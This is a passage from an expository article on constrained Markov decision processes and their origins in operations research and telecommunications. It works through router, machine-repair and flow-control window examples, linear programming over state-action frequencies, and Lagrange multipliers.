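# The operations research and telecommunications origins of Altman's "Constrained Markov Decision Processes"

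## Background: controlling a random system under limits

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a controller that acts repeatedly on a partly random system, minimizing one kind of cost while keeping others under fixed limits. Much of the theory developed through work on queues and communication networks, and Eitan Altman set out its standard form in a 1999 monograph, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The publisher, Routledge, lists delay, loss probability and throughput as typical objectives of such a controller. Machine learning researchers now also use the model for safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep learning programs from doing damage. The limit can then apply to injuries to pedestrians, for example, instead of dropped packets. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) call the CMDP the prevalent formalism for this field in *A Survey of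 Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the field's most common mathematical framework.

### A router with a buffer

A hypothetical router forwards packets over a radio link in short time slots, and its buffer holds at most three packets. The number of packets waiting (0, 1, 2 or 3) is the *state*. In each slot the controller chooses an *action*, which is to transmit at either low power or high power. Low power gets a packet through with probability 0.4, and high power does so with probability 0.8. A new packet also arrives in each slot with probability 0.3, and the router can transmit it from the next slot on. If the buffer was full at the start of the slot, the router drops the new packet.

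These figures determine the *transition probabilities*, the chances of moving from one state to each possible next state under each action. With two packets waiting and low power, the buffer shrinks to one with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, grows to three with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and otherwise stays the same. With high power, the probabilities of shrinking and growing are 0.56 and 0.06. These probabilities do not depend on how the buffer came to hold two packets. This is called the Markov property.

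A *cost* is a number that the modeller assigns to each state-action pair. The router has three costs: the number of packets waiting; the power used (1 unit at low power, 4 at high, none when the buffer is empty); and the expected number of packets dropped (0.3 in a slot that begins with a full buffer, zero otherwise). A cost that records one kind of undesired outcome step by step is a *cost signal*. A model with a single cost to minimise is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and adding further costs, each with a limit, makes it a CMDP.

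A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on what the controller has observed. An example is "use high power whenever two or more packets are waiting". A policy that includes the rule "with exactly two packets waiting, use high power a quarter of the time" is *randomised* if the action in that state is chosen by chance. Feinberg and Shwartz, in their *Introduction* to a handbook on Markov decision processes, allow a policy to depend on the whole history of the system; one that depends only on the current state and does not change over time is *stationary*. They also warn that the field has no agreed terminology for types of policy, and that authors differ on whether a stationary policy can be randomised.

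Three stationary policies for the router give these averages per slot over the long run:

| Policy | Packets waiting | Power used | Packets dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low power | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.030 |
| High power from two packets upwards | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.003 |
| Always high power | 0.42 | 1.50 | 0.001 |

No row is best in every column. *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) uses the same conflict to motivate the theory. More power gets more packets through at the first attempt, which shortens delay, but it drains the battery.

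### Adding up costs over time

The table gives long-run averages, one of three usual ways to turn a stream of costs into a single number. The successive states are X₁, X₂, …, the actions are U₁, U₂, …, the cost of action u in state x is c(x, u), and E is the expected value under the policy π.

The *total cost* over n steps is E[c(X₁, U₁) + … + c(Xₙ, Uₙ)]. It suits a task that ends, but for a router that runs indefinitely, the sum usually grows without bound, and comparing two infinite totals is useless.

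The *discounted cost* gives later steps less weight, by a factor β between 0 and 1:

C(π) = (1 − β) · E[c(X₁, U₁) + β c(X₂, U₂) + β² c(X₃, U₃) + …]

At β = 0.99, a cost that falls 100 slots later counts for about 37% of the same cost now. The factor (1 − β) in front of the sum is a convention. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Application to Wireless Communications*, a master's thesis at the Technion, Zadorojniy (2004) explains that the factor keeps the sum from becoming very large when β is close to one and makes the discounted cost of a stationary policy approach the average cost as β rises.

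The *long-run average cost* is the total cost over n steps divided by n, as n grows without end. It measures how the system performs once it has settled down, so costs in the early steps don't affect it. Suppose a router drops 1,000 packets in its first minute and none after that. Its total loss is 1,000 packets, its long-run average loss is zero, and its discounted loss is somewhere in between, depending on β.

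Machine learning papers usually write γ for β and leave out the factor (1 − β), which puts their limits on a different scale. If γ is 0.99, a limit of 0.02 per step in the normalised form becomes 2 in theirs. The papers also differ in how they discount. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use separate discount factors for reward and safety cost, while *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but adds up the cost without discounting over a fixed number of steps. To interpret a limit, the reader therefore needs to know which sum it applies to.

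### Limits and weights

Let C(π) be the main cost under policy π, and let D₁(π), …, D_K(π) be the other costs, each added up over time in the same manner. The constrained problem is then:

minimise C(π) over all policies π, subject to D_k(π) ≤ V_k for k = 1, …, K.

V_k is the limit on the k-th cost, called the *budget* in safe reinforcement learning. A policy that respects every limit is *feasible*. For the router, let C be the mean number of packets waiting, and set limits of 1.2 on mean power and 0.01 on packets dropped per slot. Of the three policies in the table, constant low power exceeds the drop limit and constant high power exceeds the power limit, so only the middle one is feasible. With a power limit of 0.5, none of the three would be feasible, since even constant low power uses 0.67.

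Feasibility can also depend on where the system starts. Under discounting, a router that starts with a full buffer may be unable to meet a loss limit that it would easily meet if it started empty. Zadorojniy notes that in ordinary MDPs, by contrast, one policy is typically optimal from every initial state.

Whoever poses the problem must specify the cost functions, the limits and, in the basic theory, the transition probabilities before any calculation starts. In networks, the costs measure quantities such as delay, power use and dropped packets. The limits often come from the application too. Zadorojniy puts the tolerable delay for voice traffic at 0.1 second, beyond which conversation quickly becomes unbearable. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes ATM (Asynchronous Transfer Mode) networks, which carried voice, video and data together.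 A user could contract for a given *quality of service*, under which the network promised bounds on loss, delay and throughput for the whole session, provided that the user's own traffic stayed within agreed rates. An engineer could take the limits V_k for such a session directly from the contract.

An older and simpler way to handle several costs is to minimise their weighted sum, C(π) + w₁D₁(π) + … + w_K D_K(π). Feinberg and Shwartz note that dynamic programming, the classical method of working out the best action from the costs that will follow it, needs a single objective and usually cannot be applied directly when there are constraints. The weighted sum has the advantage of providing that single objective.

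Choosing the weights is difficult. Suppose we compare the three router policies again, ignoring packet loss, by adding w times the power used to the number of packets waiting. At w = 0.7 the sum is smallest for constant high power, at w = 0.85 for the middle policy, and at w = 1 for constant low power, which drops a tenth of all packets. (Dropping packets even reduces the sum, because a packet that never enters the buffer never waits in it.) Someone who wants mean power to stay below 1.2 would have to find by trial that the weight should lie between about 0.75 and 0.94, and search again whenever the traffic changed. Zadorojniy raises this objection to an earlier method of power control, noting that finding the weight that produces a required average power can itself be a hard problem. In the constrained form, the engineer specifies the amount of power, and solving the problem also gives the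 matching weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar argument about safety. If a collision subtracts 100 points from a robot's reward, the robot may still collide when it expects to earn more than that elsewhere, or when the designer has misjudged how large the penalty should be. The textbook therefore recommends tracking "what must not happen" separately. That phrase is too strong, at least for limits of the form D_k(π) ≤ V_k, because a limit on expected collisions still permits collisions, up to the stated expected number. But the designer can state that number explicitly, in units that people can debate.

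### Queues and Little's law

The router is a small *queue*, a system in which items arrive, wait, receive service and leave. The *arrival rate* is the average number of items that arrive per unit of time, here 0.3 packets per slot. The *service rate* is the average number the server can finish per unit of time while busy, here 0.4 or 0.8 depending on the power. *Throughput* is the average number served per unit of time, which is lower than the arrival rate when the buffer overflows. *Delay* is the time an item spends waiting and in service, and *loss* is the share of items the system turns away or drops.

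Three of the quantities in a queue obey a simple identity:

mean number present = throughput × mean delay.

In 1961, John Little proved that the mean number of items in a queueing system equals throughput times mean delay, a result now called Little's law. Suppose that three packets arrive at a link and depart within ten milliseconds, after stays of 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds. The stays add up to 6 packet-milliseconds. Dividing by the ten milliseconds gives a mean of 0.6 packets present, and dividing by the three packets gives a mean delay of 2 milliseconds. Throughput is 0.3 packets per millisecond, and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The law holds because every moment that an item spends in the queue counts towards both the mean number present and the mean delay, as Little (2011) explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*. The order of service does not matter, and the arrivals need not be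 steady. Over a finite period that begins and ends with an empty system, the identity is exact, but it only describes what happened in that period and does not predict what will happen later.

Little's law lets a constrained control problem include a limit on mean delay. The number of packets waiting is simply the state, whereas a packet's delay is not a function of the current state and action, since it depends on when the packet arrived and when it will leave. Dividing the mean number waiting by throughput gives mean delays of about 4.1, 2.5 and 1.4 slots for the three router policies, without time-stamping any packets. A limit of W slots on mean delay becomes the condition that the mean number waiting, minus W times the throughput, must not exceed zero. Both terms are averages of quantities that can be counted in each slot, so the condition fits the form D_k(π) ≤ V_k.

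Little's law relates only averages. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, consider a maternity ward with five births a day and an average stay of 2.5 days. The ward holds 12.5 mothers on average, but they note that a hospital would need more beds than that because occupancy varies. Similarly, some packets may wait ten slots even when the mean delay is 2.5.

### Learning the policy from experience

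An engineer who knows the transition probabilities can compute a good policy before switching the router on. *Reinforcement learning* is used when those probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to list. A program tries actions, records the states and costs (or rewards) that follow, and adjusts its policy towards actions that turned out better.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually maximise a reward where network engineers minimise a cost, but the difference is only a change of sign. The basic theory needs three things in advance, and learning removes the need for one of them. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the function describing how the system moves from one state to the next is unknown, but someone must still specify the cost function and the threshold on expected cost when defining the problem. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest that the cost could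 be a signal that marks entry into an unsafe state or a measure of damage or risk.

A limit on expected cumulative cost is one of seven common ways to write a safety constraint that Wachi and colleagues compare. Others include a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a limit that must hold at every step. They count the expected cumulative form among the most popular because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, which makes the two easy to combine and lets existing methods carry over. This convenience would be the same if the cost signal counted dropped packets.

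## Linear programming over long-run frequencies

The constrained model came out of operations research, where the early examples were warehouses and machines. *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (Manne, 1960) deals with inventory control. In such problems the state is the stock on hand, the action is the size of the next order, and demand varies at random. Manne turned the search for a good ordering rule into a *linear program*, a problem in which the quantity to minimise is a weighted sum of unknown numbers and every condition on those numbers is a linear equation or inequality. The simplex method, a general way of solving linear programs, already existed. Manne thought his technique might be an efficient alternative to dynamic programming, but the link between the two fields interested him whether or not it saved any computing.

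Kallenberg, who began his doctoral research on the subject in 1976, credits F. d'Epenoux with the first linear program for discounted costs, and Manne and G. De Ghellinck with the first for long-run average costs. All three published in 1960. D'Epenoux's paper, which appeared in English in 1963 as *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, also dealt with inventory.

### Shares of time as unknowns

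A hypothetical machine repair problem is small enough to solve by hand. In each period the machine is either good or worn. A good machine wears out with probability 0.2 per period. When the machine is worn, the operator can keep running it or pay 10 for a repair that makes it good for the next period.

The unknowns in the linear program are the numbers ρ(s, a), each the long-run share of periods in which the system is in state s and the controller takes action a. For the machine, they are ρ(good), ρ(worn, repair) and ρ(worn, run on). Cyrus Derman, who built the theory of constraints on these numbers, called them *state-action frequencies*. Together they make up the *occupation measure* of a policy. If the unknown were instead the probability q of repairing a worn machine, the long-run share of good periods would be q/(q + 0.2) and the mean cost per period would be 2q/(q + 0.2). Both are nonlinear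 in q, and with hundreds of states the corresponding formulas become unmanageable.

Not every set of shares is possible. Over a long run, the number of times a system enters a state can differ from the number of times it leaves by at most one. The share of time in each state s′ must therefore equal the share of steps that lead into it:

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) p(s′ | s, a),

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ from s under action a. These are the *balance equations*. For the good state of the machine the equation reads ρ(good) = 0.8 ρ(good) + ρ(worn, repair), which simplifies to

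0.2 ρ(good) = ρ(worn, repair).

In other words, the machine wears out as often as the operator repairs it. The equation for the worn state reduces to the same one. One balance equation is always redundant, because leaving one state means entering another, so if entries and exits balance in every other state, they must also balance in the last.

The shares must also be non-negative and add up to 1, a condition known as *normalisation*. As for the cost, a pair (s, a) that takes up a share ρ(s, a) of all periods contributes c(s, a) ρ(s, a) to the average. The whole problem is then:

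minimise Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a), subject to balance, normalisation and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

For the machine the objective is 10 ρ(worn, repair). Everything is now linear, and the curve in q has gone.

A solution consists of shares of time, and the operator needs a rule. In each state, the probability of an action is its share divided by the total share of that state:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s, a′).

If the total is zero, the system spends a negligible part of its time in that state, and any action there will do. (This last step needs a condition on the system, to which the discussion returns below.)

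### A limit as one more row

Left to minimise repair costs alone, the operator would never repair anything. The machine would wear out once and stay worn, at a cost of zero. Suppose, then, that worn time may not exceed 30% of all periods. In the new unknowns the limit is

ρ(worn, repair) + ρ(worn, run on) ≤ 0.30.

This constraint is one more linear inequality, and the simplex method treats it like any other row. Since at least 70% of periods must be good, and repair periods are 0.2 times as frequent as good ones, the minimum-cost solution has ρ(good) = 0.70, ρ(worn, repair) = 0.14, and ρ(worn, run on) = 0.16. The operator should therefore repair a worn machine with probability 0.14/0.30 = 7/15, and the mean cost is 1.40 per period.

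The general constraint has the same form. If d_k(s, a) is the k-th cost signal and V_k its budget, the row is Σ d_k(s, a) ρ(s, a) ≤ V_k. Time spent in a worn state, power consumption and the mean-delay condition that follows from Little's law can all be written this way, provided that each is an average of numbers attached to states and actions.

Derman (1962), in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains*, showed for several control problems that the best rules belong to a restricted class and that linear programming finds them there. His 1970 book, *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*, extended the analysis to constraints, and Kallenberg regards its seventh chapter as the starting point for the study of constrained MDPs. Derman proved there that a policy with a memory of past periods cannot beat the linear programming solution if the system is *unichain*. A system is unichain if,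 for any fixed choice of one action per state, it ends up circulating in the same set of states wherever it starts. In such a system, the long-run shares that stationary policies can produce are exactly the solutions of the balance and normalisation conditions, and no other policy can produce shares outside that set.

The set is also convex, so any weighted average of two possible occupation measures is itself possible. According to Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, computing the optimal occupation measure is typically the first and most important step in solving a problem with several criteria and constraints. Altman worked on these quantities before he wrote his monograph. In *Markov Decision Problems, State-Action Frequencies* (1991), he and Adam Shwartz looked for classes of policies that could achieve every possible set of frequencies, including in systems with infinitely many states.

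Discounting changes only the balance equations. With discount factor β and probability μ(s′) of starting in s′, they become

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − β) μ(s′) + β Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s, a) p(s′ | s, a).

The extra term explains why the best policy under a discounted limit can depend on the starting state. If β is 0.9 and the discounted share of time spent worn may not exceed 0.3, a machine that starts out good needs a repair probability of about 0.36, at a normalised cost of 1.07. A machine that starts out worn needs a repair probability of 0.73, at a cost of 2.18, because its initial time in the worn state counts towards the limit.

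### How much randomisation a limit requires

Without the limit, there would have been no need to randomise repairs with a probability of 7/15. Wolfe and Dantzig (1959), in *Linear Programming in a Markov Chain*, explained why by counting equations. With n states there are n balance equations, one of them redundant, so adding the normalisation gives n independent equations. The simplex method returns a *basic* solution, which has no more positive unknowns than there are independent equations, so at most n of the shares are positive. If the policy keeps visiting all n states, each state needs at least one positive share, so none can have a second. If the policy abandons some states, their equations drop out and the same argument applies to the remaining states. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies* (1960), a note published in the same issue as Manne's article, also used the properties of linear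 programs to prove that Manne's problem has an optimal solution without randomisation.

Adding K limits adds K rows, so a basic solution can have up to n + K positive shares. Once each state has one action, at most K actions remain. The policy can randomise between two actions in each of K states, or among K + 1 actions in a single state. The machine has two states and one limit, and all three of its shares are positive. A limit that the solution meets with room to spare adds no randomisation, because the unused margin is also a positive unknown and takes one of the n + K places.

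Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved the result for long-run averages, with finitely many states and actions and a unichain system. It guarantees that some optimal policy randomises this little, though others may randomise more. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, obtained the same bound for discounted rewards, even with infinitely many states. They also pointed out that a policy that randomises in only one state may still have to do so infinitely often, each time the system returns to that state. They proposed instead a policy that randomises only during an initial period and then uses one fixed action in each state.

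The operator of the machine could use a coin in two ways. One is to toss it in every period when the machine is worn, with a 7/15 chance of repair. The other is to toss it once, on the first day, and adopt the policy "always repair" with probability 0.84 and "never repair" otherwise. Always repairing keeps a machine worn for one sixth of the time at a mean cost of 1.67. With the single toss, the expected share of worn time is therefore 0.84 × 1/6 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.30, and the expected cost is 1.40, as before. The two methods give the same averages across a large fleet, but under the second a single machine is either worn a sixth of the time or worn for good. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, warn against assuming that a coin tossed at every step mixes the long-run frequencies in the coin's own proportions; here, a 0.47 chance of repair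 in each worn period gives the same average frequencies as a 0.84 chance of always repairing.

The operator can also do without the coin. Ross showed that, for a single constraint, a round-robin type of policy is optimal. Such a policy replaces chance with a fixed rotation. The operator could repeatedly number the worn periods from 1 to 15 and repair in the same seven each time. This gives exactly the same shares as the linear program but requires keeping a counter.

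### Systems that can settle in more than one place

The machine model is unichain because every good machine eventually wears out, whatever the operator does. Kallenberg gives an example with three states that fails this condition. The process never leaves state 2, which earns a reward of 1 per period. From state 3 the controller can stay or move to state 2, and from state 1 it must move to 2 or 3. The starting probabilities of the three states are 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. A constraint limits the expected share of time in state 2 to one half, so the mean reward can't exceed one half.

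No stationary policy is optimal. If the policy gives any positive probability to leaving state 3, the system eventually leaves and is certain to end in state 2, which exceeds the limit of one half. If the policy never leaves state 3, the system reaches state 2 with probability at most 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16, which is below the limit. The optimal policy moves from state 3 to state 2 with probability 1/9 in the first period and never again. This adds 9/16 × 1/9 = 1/16 and brings the total to one half. A controller needs to know the current period to follow such a policy.

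The general case took some time to solve. Derman remarked in his book that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of the program over frequencies for such systems, even without constraints. Kallenberg recalls that this sentence prompted him and his supervisor, Arie Hordijk, to start work. Their *Linear Programming and Markov Decision Chains* (1979) showed that a single linear program finds a policy with the best long-run average in any finite MDP. For problems with constraints, Derman and Veinott's *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972) had already removed the unichain restriction using Dantzig and Wolfe's decomposition, which splits a large linear program into a master problem and smaller ones. Hordijk and Kallenberg's *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984) then gave an algorithm for computing an optimal policy, which in general is randomised and changes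 over time. It also gave conditions under which a stationary policy is good enough.

Kallenberg admits that the general algorithm is unattractive in practice, because it works through every policy that fixes one action per state. A system with 20 states and two actions in each has more than a million such policies. Even checking whether a system is unichain is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large system. Engineers usually have an easier way to check. Beutler and Ross assume that the system can reach one particular state from every other state under every non-randomised stationary policy. For the machine this is the worn state, and for the router of the previous section it is the empty buffer. Under discounting the difficulty disappears, and a feasible problem always has a stationary optimal policy.

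### Failure limits and Arizona's roads

Derman's *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure* (1963), which predates packet-switched networks, considers a piece of equipment that an inspector periodically classifies by its condition. The owner then decides whether to maintain or replace it. The goal is to maximize the expected time between replacements while keeping the probability of having to replace the equipment from certain undesirable states below prescribed limits.

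Kolesar (1967), in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, studied a closely related problem with a bound on the probability that the equipment fails in service. He found that if the equipment ages, the best policy is a *randomised control limit rule*. The owner replaces anything worn beyond a certain point, keeps anything in better condition, and chooses at random at the boundary. Linear programming determines the rule. The pattern is the same as in the machine example, but the constraint here is on breakdowns. Safety constraints therefore did not develop solely from limits on dropped packets. One of the earliest constraints in the field limited an undesired physical event, though one that an inspector could recognise and count.

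The State of Arizona applied the method on a much larger scale. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a system that produced maintenance policies for each mile of the state's 7,400-mile highway network. According to *20/30 Hindsight* (Wang and Zaniewski, 1996), the system used a Markov process to describe how traffic and weather wear down the pavement and how much it improves at different levels of funding. A linear program then minimised the total cost in dollars, subject to constraints that kept the network's pavement at specified standards.

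Golabi and colleagues report that the system saved 14 million dollars in its first year, fiscal 1980–81, almost a third of Arizona's budget for preserving its roads. They forecast savings of another 101 million over the following four years. Both figures are the developers' own estimates. But the scale of the application is not in doubt, since a public agency was using a linear program over a Markov model to run its maintenance at the start of the 1980s.

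Roads also make the randomisation easier to accept. An agency that maintains thousands of miles can interpret ρ(s, a) as the share of the network that is in condition s and receives treatment a. If the machine were a stretch of highway, repairing with probability 7/15 would mean resurfacing seven of every fifteen worn miles. The agency would not have to choose at random, and its budget office could read the total directly from the solution.

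### Prices in place of limits

Beutler and Ross approached the constrained problem through dynamic programming, with communication systems, computers and production in mind. They argued that the long-run average is the natural criterion for a network, because it handles so many blocks of data in a short time that discounting hardly matters. They mentioned caps on how often a system crashes and on the throughput of its parts as possible constraints. Their method replaced the constraint with a penalty proportional to the constrained cost.

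For the machine, let the operator pay λ for every worn period, in addition to 10 for every repair. Three policies then have these mean costs:

| Policy | Share worn | Repair cost | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Repair with probability 7/15 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Always repair | 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 2.17 |

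The cheapest policy is never to repair if the price is below 2 and always to repair if it is above 2. At exactly 2, the three policies and every other repair probability tie. The Lagrange multiplier, the price that matches the limit, is therefore 2. It is the rate at which the mean repair cost falls as the limit is relaxed, so raising the limit from 30% to 31% would lower that cost by 0.02, from 1.40 to 1.38.

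The price is useful because of a short argument that Beutler and Ross state for rewards and that works equally well for costs. Let C be the main cost, D the constrained cost and V its limit. Suppose a policy f minimises C + λD among all policies, for some λ ≥ 0, and uses up the limit exactly, so that D(f) = V. Any other policy u that respects the limit has D(u) ≤ V. Then

C(f) + λV ≤ C(u) + λD(u) ≤ C(u) + λV,

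and so C(f) ≤ C(u). No permitted policy is cheaper than f. The constrained problem has become an ordinary MDP with a single cost, which dynamic programming can solve, plus a search for the right λ.

Beutler and Ross prove that the constrained cost of the best policy never increases as the multiplier λ rises, which makes the search for the right λ orderly. But the cost may jump down past the limit, as it does for the machine at λ = 2. They show that at the λ where this happens, two non-randomised policies are optimal, one on each side of the limit. Choosing between them at each step with a suitably biased coin brings the constrained cost exactly to the limit. In a note added in proof, they report the stronger result that an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

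This is the main objection to using a fixed penalty as a substitute for a limit. An operator who tunes the penalty for worn time will see the worn share drop from 100% to 17% as λ passes 2, and no setting will reliably produce 30%. Even the correct penalty, λ = 2, doesn't determine the policy, because a machine that is always worn then scores as well as one that meets the limit. Likewise, no weight singles out a policy among the router's three that uses the full power allowance of 1.2. To hit the limit, the controller needs both the multiplier and the randomisation. The linear program's shares give the randomisation, and the simplex method produces the multiplier as a by-product.

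The required multiplier may be infinite if the limit is set at the lowest value that any policy can reach. For example, suppose a system has a single state, and the controller picks a number a between 0 and 1, earns √a and incurs a constrained cost of a, with a limit of zero. Only a = 0 is allowed, but for any finite λ of at least one half, √a − λa is largest at a = 1/(4λ²), which is above zero. This case could arise in Beutler and Ross's setting because they allowed a continuous range of actions. In a unichain system with finitely many states and actions, the linear program always yields a finite multiplier if the problem is feasible.

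*Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems*, published in *Management Science*, concludes that limiting the risk of failure appears essentially equivalent to assigning failure a penalty. It addresses a common situation in which the owner of some equipment cannot say what a failure costs, only that it costs orders of magnitude more than a replacement. The article therefore bounds the average hazard over the rest of the replacement cycle whenever the owner decides not to replace. The solution is a single non-randomised policy. A sensitivity analysis then gives the range of failure costs for which ordinary cost minimisation would lead to the same policy.

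That conclusion would hold for the machine if the limit on worn time were exactly one sixth. The best policy would then be to repair every time, and any penalty above 2 would lead the operator to it, so the operator would need to know only that the true cost of a worn period was more than 2. With the limit at 30%, the equivalence fails because the least-cost policy that meets the limit is a mixture, which is optimal only at the single penalty where it ties with the policies it combines.

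## Delay limits in flow control and link sharing

In the 1980s, computer networking researchers studied similar limits, but on mean delay instead of worn time or breakdowns. They asked how many packets a sender may have in the network at once, and whose packets a shared link should send first. The optimal controller was a counter for the first problem and a priority list for the second, with a small amount of randomisation or rotation to hit the limit exactly. Networks could easily run both.

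### Windows

Demand can exceed what a network can carry, however well it routes traffic. Gallager explains in *Flow Control* that if nothing restricts new packets, queues grow at the busiest links and delays may exceed the specified maximum. Eventually some buffers fill, nodes discard packets, and senders must retransmit them, which wastes capacity when it is scarce. Flow control is any method of restricting the traffic that enters the network to prevent this.

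A widely used method is the *window*. The receiver returns an acknowledgement for each packet that arrives, and the sender may have at most W unacknowledged packets outstanding. With a window of 3, the sender transmits three packets and then waits for an acknowledgement before it transmits a fourth. If the network slows down, the acknowledgements come back more slowly, so the sender transmits more slowly too. The sender only has to count its own unacknowledged packets and needs no information about the queues along the way.

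Choosing W is hard because a small window leaves the link idle while the sender waits, and a large one fills the queues. Lazar (1981), in *Optimal control of queueing networks*, found that a window gives the highest throughput possible while keeping mean delay below a fixed bound, and that the window size is easy to derive from the bound. Lazar (1983), in *The throughput time delay function of an M/M/1 queue*, develops this result for a single link fed by a source whose rate the controller can vary. (M/M/1 means one server with random arrivals and random service times, both of the exponential kind described below.) Lazar (1983), in *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, extends the result to networks in which a heavier load raises both throughput and delay, so that maximising throughput with no limit on delay would mean admitting all traffic.

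### A delay limit of 33 milliseconds

Suppose a link transmits 100 packets per second on average, and a sender offers new packets at the same average rate whenever its window is open. Acknowledgements return instantly. Transmission times and the gaps between new packets are both *exponential*, which means that the chance of a transmission finishing or a new packet arriving in the next millisecond does not depend on how long the wait has already lasted.

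The state is the number of unacknowledged packets, from 0 to W. The number rises by one at a rate of 100 per second when it is below W, and falls by one at the same rate when it is above 0. Over a long run, the system moves from k to k + 1 packets as often as it moves from k + 1 back to k. Since the two rates are equal, it spends as much time with k + 1 packets as with k. It therefore spends 1/(W + 1) of the time in each of the W + 1 states.

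The link is idle only in state 0, so it works for a share W/(W + 1) of the time. The mean number of packets present is W/2, halfway between 0 and W, and Little's law gives the delay:

throughput = 100 · W/(W + 1) packets per second,

mean delay = (W/2) / throughput = (W + 1)/200 seconds.

| Window | Throughput (packets/s) | Mean packets present | Mean delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 10 |
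| 3 | 75.0 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 6 | 85.7 | 3.0 | 35 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 4.5 | 50 |

If mean delay may not exceed 33 milliseconds, a window of 5 leaves some of the allowance unused and a window of 6 exceeds it. The sender can go between them by transmitting a sixth packet only with probability q. When five packets are outstanding and a new one is ready, the sender tosses a coin with that bias and either transmits the packet or drops it. The system now moves from five packets to six at a rate of 100q instead of 100, so it spends q times as long in state 6 as in each of the others. The relative weights of the states are 1 for each of the numbers 0 to 5 and q for the number 6, and they add up to 6 + q. This gives

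throughput = 100 · (5 + q)/(6 + q),

mean number present = (15 + 6q)/(6 + q),

mean delay = (15 + 6q) / (100 · (5 + q)).

Setting the delay to 0.033 seconds gives 15 + 6q = 3.3 · (5 + q), or 2.7q = 1.5, so q = 5/9. Throughput is then 100 · 50/59, about 84.7 packets per second. With one delay limit, the policy randomises in one state, as expected from the counting argument for linear programs.

The coin adds 1.4 packets per second to the throughput of a plain window of 5, so most engineers would probably leave it out. The gain from the window itself is much larger. Mean delay in a queue with arrival rate λ and service rate 100 is 1/(100 − λ) seconds, so a sender that ignored acknowledgements and transmitted at a constant average rate would have to hold λ to 69.7 packets per second to keep mean delay within 33 milliseconds. At 84.7 packets per second, its mean delay would be 66 milliseconds.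 The counter therefore halves the delay at the same throughput, or adds 15 packets per second at the same delay. Stidham and Weber, in *Markov decision models*, note that the benefit of controlling queues dynamically can take either form.

Lazar also analysed how the maximum throughput depends on the permitted delay. For the example link, raising the limit from 20 to 21 milliseconds adds about 0.95 packets per second, from 33 to 34 adds 0.48, and from 50 to 51 adds 0.18. These figures are approximately the Lagrange multipliers of the constrained problem, in packets per second per millisecond.

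### Why a window is optimal

Lazar calls the optimal control *bang-bang*, a term from control theory for a controller that always uses one extreme or the other. The sender transmits as fast as it can until the window is full and then stops, rather than slowing down gradually as the number of outstanding packets rises.

For the example link, the reason lies in the delay condition. As with the router, Little's law turns it into a limit on the mean number of packets present, here 0.033 times throughput. Since throughput is 100 times the share of time that the link is busy, the condition becomes

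mean number present − 3.3 · (share of time busy) ≤ 0.

Each moment with k ≥ 1 packets present therefore adds k − 3.3 to the left-hand side. Time with one, two or three packets present adds −2.3, −1.3 or −0.3, which can offset the 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 added by time with four, five or six packets.

The relative time of a state is the time the system spends in it divided by the time it spends empty. By holding packets back, the sender can reduce the time spent in a given state. But it can never make the time in state k longer than the time in state k − 1, because packets arrive no faster than the link removes them. So every state has a relative time of at most 1. The link is equally busy in all states from 1 upwards, so time in any of them contributes equally to throughput, but time in higher states uses more of the delay allowance. The best plan is therefore to fill the states in order, beginning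 with the lowest. Filling states 1 to 5 completely leaves an allowance of 2.3 + 1.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 − 1.7 = 1.5. State 6 would need 2.7, so the sender can fill only 1.5/2.7 = 5/9 of it, and none of state 7. Slowing down gradually would replace time in low states with time in high ones, which uses more of the allowance for the same throughput.

The same argument works if the sender has a different maximum rate c. With service rate μ, the relative time in state k is then at most (c/μ)ᵏ instead of 1, and the lowest states still add the least delay. Only the window size and the coin's bias change.

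### From one link to a network

Lazar computed the window from the bound on delay, the maximum offered load, and the *Norton equivalent* of the network. A packet usually crosses several links, and the Norton equivalent replaces the whole network of queues with a single server whose speed depends on how many packets the network contains. The name comes from circuit theory, where an engineer can replace a complicated circuit with a simple one that behaves identically at its terminals.

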